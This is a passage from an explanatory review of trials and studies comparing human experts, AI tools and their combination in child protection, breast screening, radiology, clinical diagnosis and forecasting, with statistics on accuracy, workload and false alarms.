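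The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's decisions. The table gives visits per 100 children, counted from 30 days after the first report. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
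|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, with injury visits down 21%, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level. An index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not the index, and some other ways of combining the measures gave weaker results. The number of later reports and removals to foster care didn't change detectably. This is promising evidence from a trial with real consequences, but the trial needs repeating.

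When workers could see the score, they seem to have become better at choosing which children to investigate among those with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, instead of 6%. The improvement didn't come from more investigations, or from investigating more of the children with high scores.

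Workers could already look up nearly all the information the tool used. In principle, this is the high information overlap that Amin and colleagues warn about, based on their model. But a worker with a few minutes per family may not find or absorb a long case history. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised that history and left teams more time to consider what had changed. The teams' notes support this a little, since they mentioned family structure and the timing of events slightly more often. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases.

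The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers who had the score made better decisions than the score alone would have. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided, so this apparent advantage rests on calculations about what would have happened. There is good reason to expect it, though, because the tool didn't use what the caller had just reported, and it predicted which children were at risk, not which would benefit from a visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have done little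 for them.

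## Does medical AI work better as an adviser or with some decisions of its own?

In breast screening, unlike in courts and child protection, researchers have run large trials in which software makes some of the decisions. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) separately. If they disagree, other radiologists may decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer, and many programmes are short of radiologists.

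In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI advised radiologists on the diagnosis and decided only how many of them read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. In the AI group, the software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman.

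The Spanish AITIC trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026), gave the same software more authority by partly delegating the reading of scans to it. The trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the software cleared low-risk scans with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

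| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk scans | One radiologist with AI | AI alone |
| Higher-risk scans | Two radiologists with AI | Two radiologists with AI |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without | 7.3 with AI, 6.3 without |
| False alarms or recalls | Same rate of false alarms | Recalls up from 4.8% to 5.5% |
| Reading by radiologists | Down 44.2% | Down 63.6% |

### What MASAI found

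The main worry was that less reading would mean more missed cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The data are compatible with an 18% increase as well as with the 12% reduction that the news site ecancer reported.

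In MASAI, screening with AI found more cancers with less work and no more false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and little from the fall in interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar underlying cancer rates, but screen-detected and interval cancers together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Some of the extra cancers were probably ones that, without AI, would be found at the next screening. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case treatment would not have helped those women. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity, and only longer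 follow-up can distinguish them.

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show synergy. It also can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks on the images and how much from its choice of which scans got a second reader.

According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, the ScreenTrustCAD trial compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI and with AI alone. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (interval 7% fewer to 4% more). These figures cover only the cancers found, and software could match two radiologists on that measure while recalling more healthy women.

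The same review describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study of purely advisory AI in a programme where one radiologist reads each scan. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. Advice alone can therefore improve breast screening.

### What AITIC found

In the AITIC trial, the AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%) but recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). The results could not rule out an unacceptable rise in recalls, so the strategy did not meet the trial's criterion for recalls.

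Whether the extra recalls are worth it depends on how serious a false alarm is. Per 1,000 women, the AI strategy recalled about seven more and found one more cancer, or about six false alarms per extra cancer. Standard reading recalled 48 women to find 6.3 cancers, or 6.6 false alarms per cancer. The AI strategy thus produced about as many false alarms for each extra cancer as the programme already accepted for each cancer found by standard reading.

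The results also differed by type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women per 1,000 screened. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, it cut the reading workload by 65.5%, while detection and recall rates stayed about the same.

Both strategies covered the same women, so differences between patients can't explain the results. But the programme could treat a cancer that either strategy found, so the trial can't show how many interval cancers or deaths there would have been with each strategy alone. A cancer that both strategies missed would not be counted as a miss for either one.

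ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, gives a more flattering count in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), with 11 cancers missed with AI and 54 without it. The difference is 43, but the detection rates imply that the AI strategy found only about 30 more cancers. The count of 11 may leave out cancers that radiologists missed in the scans they did read. In 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists in the standard strategy had spotted the cancer, so these were probably hard to see.

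Both trials used version 1.7 of the software. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening and version 2.1 to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. With version 2.1, a second reader would see more of the cancers that radiologists can already find, but the update was no better at picking out the ones they miss.

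### How much work does each design save?

If a radiologist reads every scan, AI can cut the number of readings by half at most. Saving more requires letting AI clear some scans without a radiologist. But counting readings can exaggerate the benefit, because disagreements take time to settle.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined replacing the second radiologist with AI at two centres. The change halved the number of human readings. At the centre that reviewed only cases where the two readings disagreed, the share of cases needing review rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. If a review takes five times as long as a single reading, the change saved 40% of the total time across the two centres.

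Norwegian researchers were more doubtful in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. They concluded that halving the screening work would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because reading a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds and the same radiologists also examine women with symptoms.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which used AI to find more cancers rather than to save work. Radiologists at a UK centre first read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they couldn't defer to it. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the mammogram, two or three senior colleagues reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked. The AI could trigger another review but couldn't cancel a recall.

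### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested purely advisory AI on chest X-rays, with less encouraging results. In the study, 227 radiologists examined X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various findings. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the round, also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

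The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combined gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a finding a near-zero probability and did harm when they gave it an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

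To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without AI)

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what they already know. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. In this model, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own (correlation neglect). The model fitted much better than versions in which they allowed for the overlap.

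Radiologists who ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move their estimates in the wrong direction, which could explain the harm. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain it, because their estimates would still move in the right direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain lung condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence becomes more confident, because 30% is above the usual 10%. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so the radiologist should probably become less confident.

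Agarwal and colleagues sorted their cases by how ignoring the overlap would shift the radiologist's estimate. The last column shows the measured change in average error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction.

| Direction of the push | Share of cases | Change in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 |
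| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 |

Weighted by their share of cases, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, because small losses in three-quarters of the cases cancelled large improvements in the other quarter.

Other doctors also give AI predictions too little weight and count some evidence twice. *AI adoption by human experts* gave primary care physicians a diagnostic signal and told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a dipstick test of the same accuracy. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the test, and about a third largely ignored the AI. When they saw the AI's prediction along with a signal that repeated it, they treated the repetition as new evidence.

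### Assigning each scan to the AI or a radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. For each level of AI prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 and the AI's cost nothing, and they varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, the share that should go to radiologists grows to about half, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate assignment made fewer errors than sending every case to an unaided radiologist, and it saved about $5 a patient. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they should see the AI's prediction in many more cases.

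AI advice helped radiologists most when the AI was nearly certain that a finding was absent, but even then the AI alone did better. This supports AITIC's choice of which scans to clear without a radiologist. However, AITIC's radiologists saw the AI's findings on all the other scans, and Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest hiding at least some of those findings. AITIC can't show whether that would work better, because it had no strategy in which radiologists read the remaining scans unaided.

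The chest X-ray result may not apply to breast screening. A mark on a mammogram gives the radiologist a specific spot to check, which a probability alone does not. The chest X-ray analysis also treats one finding at a time, but a hospital can't easily have the AI assess a patient's lungs and a radiologist assess the same patient's heart. Radiologists who know that the AI handles the easy cases may also read the rest differently.

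Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data and found a small average gain. He scored yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, while Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis scored probability estimates on two. On his measure, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error in every 190 judgments. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. These are correlations, so they don't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

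One argument for keeping radiologists involved is that they know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions made them use the clinical history less. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most informative, but with AI, radiologists' accuracy got worse in those cases. Using the history somewhat less is reasonable when the AI has made the image more informative, but the drop was about 2.6 times what the researchers' model of rational behaviour could justify.

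Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

Experience may change how radiologists use advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable or stopped checking so carefully. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but deaths are too rare and have too many causes to reveal a modest rise in errors.

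### Doctors with language models

A radiology AI gives a fixed answer about an image, but a language model can discuss a whole case, which might make its advice easier to use. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 doctors and a set of written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Part of that gap may reflect skill at using the model, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the model-only test, while the doctors had to work out for themselves how to use GPT-4.

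Later research confirms that a model alone can outperform doctors on written records. In a 2026 study in *Science*, researchers compared the diagnoses of two senior doctors with those of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, for randomly selected emergency patients. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 was correct or nearly so in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors, according to B2B News (2026). The reviewers who judged the diagnoses didn't know which came from the model. But o1 worked only from text, while emergency doctors can also see and examine the patient. The researchers called for trials in real care, according to the abstract reproduced by MedicalBrief.

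A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, summarised by HealthDay (2026), found that language models were highly accurate at final diagnoses but worse at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list early on to decide which tests to order. A model that is good at naming the most likely disease could still leave out a less likely but more dangerous one.

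The largest test with real patients was in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model built into their record system. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

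Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. With so few failures, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Officers with the model were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but the model made no detectable difference to several specific decisions, such as whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly.

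The effect may have been small partly because officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% of its advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' choice about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases. Officers seem to have relied on the advice too little, although they may have known things about their patients that the records left out.

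The Kenyan trial had no group in which the model decided alone. GPT-4's high score on written cases doesn't show that it would have treated these patients better, because someone still has to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

### Where AI can decide without a clinician

Regulators have mostly approved medical AI to support clinicians. ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges that neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the software's European certificate permits using Transpara the way AITIC tested it. The Norwegian researchers read the European Union's AI Act as requiring people to oversee medical decisions made by AI. They add that the meaning of "overseen" is still unsettled and might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

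An early exception was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient, without a specialist interpreting the image.

Utah has gone further by letting an AI chatbot renew patients' prescriptions with no doctor involved, which no other US state had allowed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, gives the shortage of clinicians as the reason for the pilot. Utah runs the pilot with the company Doctronic, and the state's medical board wants it stopped.

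Renewing a prescription is a narrower decision than making a diagnosis, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the chatbot has to judge whether anything has changed. It can err by renewing a drug that has become dangerous for the patient or by refusing one the patient still needs. What happens without the chatbot also matters, because a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the drug.

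A high rate of agreement with doctors would be little evidence of the chatbot's safety, because a program that approved everything would also match doctors' decisions on every routine request. A useful evaluation would report how often the chatbot catches patients who need a change of treatment and what happens to those it misses.

Test conditions can also distort estimates of how safe a medical chatbot is. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the study's exam-style format forced the chatbot to choose one of four lettered answers. A patient at home would describe their symptoms in their own words and could answer follow-up questions. The 51.6% figure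 may therefore be a poor estimate of how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, but a better score on a more natural test wouldn't show whether patients with emergencies go to hospital in time.

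## Should human forecasters still adjust what AI predicts?

Researchers can compare people and AI more reliably in forecasting than in bail or medicine. Predictions usually don't affect the outcome of an election or a hurricane, so there is no selective labels problem, and researchers can score people and AI on identical questions. The human benchmark is superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

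### AI against the best forecasters

The main benchmark is ForecastBench, the set of questions on which Byun and Wilder compared people with GPT-5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead of the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

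The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to set the final probability. A test of whether it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute describes them as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

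Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms where people bet or vote on events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. Cassi's system then ranked above superforecasters on the platform questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events.

The comparison is weakest on the human side because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but the adjustment grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until those results appear, ForecastBench can support no stronger conclusion than "likely parity".

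Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison in more detail. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections still deserve attention. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Some of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are also unlike the problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters. An AI could also score well by copying market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

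*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much of forecasters' scores could come from copying market prices. Everyone, including the superforecasters, saw a market price from ten days before the deadline. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing significantly better. On the benchmark's 100-point index, copying the price they saw would have scored 70.9, and copying the newer price from deadline day would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6, based on only 57 questions, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Copying therefore doesn't account for Cassi's position, though it could account for much of what weaker systems achieve.

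Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the stale baseline by testing people and AI at the same time. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, answer the same new questions. The professionals have three days and can discuss their forecasts, which answers another of Good Judgment's complaints, and the bots can't see what they decide. The platform then calculates:

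score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below shows what each average score means in a typical case.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened, if professionals gave it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
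| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The spring result rests on 99 questions and is compatible with a small lead for either professionals or bots (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The newest result, from the summer, was nearly an exact tie (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. These questions resolve within months, so the results show little about forecasts five years ahead.

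Some sceptics have changed their views in response to the results. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he considers them close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his explanation is specific enough to check. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it doesn't need the shortcuts that people call judgment. He also says that it can't open some web pages, is sometimes too confident, and misses connections that other forecasters make. A person who notices that the AI never opened the document that settles a question has a good reason to change its forecast, but a feeling that 60% is a bit low is a much weaker reason when the AI is about as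 good as the person.

### Forecasters with an AI assistant

Two equally accurate forecasters can do better together if they make different mistakes. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One version of the assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, and another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates (how often similar events happen). People with either version were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group.

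Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant also helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment didn't isolate the reason. A specific number may stop people from guessing wildly, or discussing the question may help even when the number is poor. The quality of the advice may still matter. One unusual question had a large influence on the results, and without it the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

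The control group also had an AI, an older model that gave no probabilities. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a better assistant over a worse one, which is neither augmentation nor synergy as defined earlier.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot with 78 people in Berkeley, California, that also measured the AI alone. Participants worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events, but each person entered their own forecast. Ming afterwards sorted the participants who had AI into three styles of use. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25. It leaves out one participant with an invalid score.

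| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned with the AI and outperformed it. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective. General cognitive ability didn't predict who forecast well with AI. According to the paper, the nine "matched or exceeded" the market, although their 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

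The nine people worked in teams of three, so they may come from as few as three teams, and grouping people by how they worked makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from the forecaster's skill. The average across all three styles is more informative for an institution that can't choose its staff after seeing how they work. That average is about 13.5, only slightly better than the 14.7 for people without AI and much worse than the 5.5 for AI alone. The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. This is uncomfortable for any office that asks staff to form a view and then check it with AI, but a result from nine people only justifies repeating the experiment. Ming was preparing a larger one.

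### When averaging helps

An institution can also collect the two forecasts separately and combine them by formula, so that nobody has to decide whom to believe. Suppose an AI's forecasts of a product's weekly sales typically miss by 10 units and a planner's by 12, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The expected squared errors are 100 and 144. The squared error of their average is:

(100 + 144 + 2 × ρ × 10 × 12) / 4

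Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

| Correlation of errors | AI alone | Equal average | Best weight on the planner | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 73 | 39% | 71 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 91 | 32% | 87 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 109 | 8% | 99.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 115 | 0% | 100 |

With nearly unrelated errors, the planner's forecast removes more than a quarter of the AI's squared error, even though the planner is the weaker forecaster. At a correlation of 0.8, a simple average is worse than the AI alone. In general, the planner's forecast deserves some weight only if the correlation is below the AI's typical error divided by the planner's, which here is 10/12 or 0.83. (Above that, the best weight is negative, which few institutions would trust themselves to use.)

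As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out, a less accurate forecaster can be the better partner for an AI. If an AI misses by 10, averaging its forecast equally with that of a second AI that also misses by 10, with errors correlated at 0.9, only reduces the squared error from 100 to 95. Averaging it with the forecast of a person who misses by 14, with a correlation of 0.1, reduces it to 81. But if the person misses by 20, an equal average raises the squared error to 145, even at a correlation of 0.2. That person's forecast still helps if it gets a weight of 14%, which reduces the squared error to 91.

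Byun and Wilder prove that someone can gain from any AI whose forecast adds some information to their own if they know exactly how their errors relate to the AI's, but this is hard to know. At the correlation of 0.96 they found on ForecastBench, an equal average of the two forecasts is more accurate than the better forecaster only if the other's typical error is at most about 2% larger.

When an AI model forecasts much better than a person, combining their predictions can be less accurate than using the model's alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. On a rank correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best of three trained investors scored 0.45.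 Combining their predictions gave 0.67.

Everyone in the tournament saw the same standard summaries, so the investors had little private information to contribute. The pooling rules also gave a much weaker forecaster a full vote. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check adds noise to a forecast and makes it worse. Only one combination did better than Gemini alone. It paired Gemini with another strong model (0.77), and the gain could be due to chance.

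A pooled ranking from 346 managers scored only 0.19 for accuracy over all pairs of projects, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The managers mostly confused mediocre projects with one another, which costs an investor little.

Pooling forecasts worked better at the hedge fund Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested the firm's AI system on 1,610 questions from 322 betting markets. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AI 0.126, where lower is better. A blend with two-thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106, so adding the AI's forecasts improved accuracy even though the AI alone was less accurate than the market.

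On an easier set of 76 questions, the blend scored 0.079 and the AI alone scored 0.075. The AI's instructions already included the market price (without the price, it scored 0.085), so blending the price in again probably counted it twice. Seventy-six questions is also a small sample for learning the right weights.

These were backtests, in which an AI "predicts" events that have already happened while researchers try to hide later news from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus distrusts claims, based on such tests, that AI matches superforecasters, because information about the outcome can leak in. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked such information. Even under pessimistic assumptions, the leaks changed their score by less than 1%, so they probably don't explain the gain. A market price combines the views of many traders with money at stake,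 some of whom may use AI. The result supports combining AI with a good market, which is different from letting one expert adjust the AI's forecasts.

Some adjustments don't need a person. Bridgewater's AI tended to give probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues corrected this with a formula that multiplies the log odds by about 1.73, turning 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. They also ran the system ten times on each question and averaged the answers, which removed much of the random variation. A forecaster who routinely moves the AI's probabilities away from 50% may be right to do so, but a formula makes that correction more consistently.

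People and programs can also trade in the same market, where the price combines their forecasts. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had 97 researchers and a set of simple trading programs bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The mixed market did better than the programs alone in four fields and worse in two. Neither the people nor the programs predicted the results well enough for combining them to matter much. Averaged across the fields, the error was 0.45 for the mixed market and 0.47 for the programs, compared with 0.50 for answering 50% every time. The programs gave every finding a chance between 61% and 76%, so they barely distinguished one from another. In the three fields that also had a market with people only, that market did slightly better than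 the mixed one.

### Hurricane forecasts

At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters compare several computer models and then issue the official forecast themselves. They have used AI models since June 2025. In the 2025 hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model was one of the best at predicting where storms would go.

The AI model's predictions of storm paths in the 2025 season were closer on average than the official forecasts. The forecasters had the AI's predictions to work with, so they seem to have lost some of the model's accuracy, and on average they would have done better to copy it. This compares people using AI with AI alone, and it shows no synergy for storm paths.

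A single season has few storms, however, and it's easier to identify the best model after the season than before it. Relying on several models loses forecasters some accuracy in a year when one model excels, but protects them in a year when that model fails. Forecasters also tend to avoid large changes between consecutive forecasts, because emergency managers can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. This caution may make individual forecasts less accurate but the series more useful.

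The case for keeping people in charge is stronger for decisions that depend on the storm's predicted path than for the prediction itself. Someone has to decide which stretch of coast to warn, weighing a needless evacuation against people caught in a flood, and explain the danger to those who must leave. They can do this without changing the predicted path. The center could start from the best available combination of models, let forecasters change the predicted path if they state a reason, and record whether the changes helped. If they helped only in some kinds of storm, forecasters would know to leave the path unchanged in the others.

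### Sales forecasts

Planners routinely change the sales forecasts their software produces, and companies have kept records of these changes for decades. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was also much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

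Forecasters usually need a reason to make a large change to a software forecast, such as a promotion or a lost customer that the software doesn't know about, but a small change may only be a reaction to last week's random variation. A company could gain accuracy by blocking small changes and asking for a reason for the rest. The software in question used conventional statistical methods, whereas modern AI can take promotions into account if someone records them, which leaves fewer good reasons to adjust its forecasts.

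Revilla and colleagues ran a large field experiment that varied how much people were involved in forecasting retail demand. According to a summary by Chakravorti and colleagues, automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecast covered a short period, while people improved the forecasts when demand was stable and the period was long.

By contrast, *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining people and machines, describes human judgment as critical where conditions are complex or uncertain. The two views may concern different kinds of uncertainty. When sales jump around from day to day, most of the movement is noise, and a planner who reacts to it makes the forecast worse. But when a competitor closes or a port shuts, past data are little help and a planner may know something useful. Chakravorti and colleagues cite another study of product demand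 that found people most valuable for such rare events.

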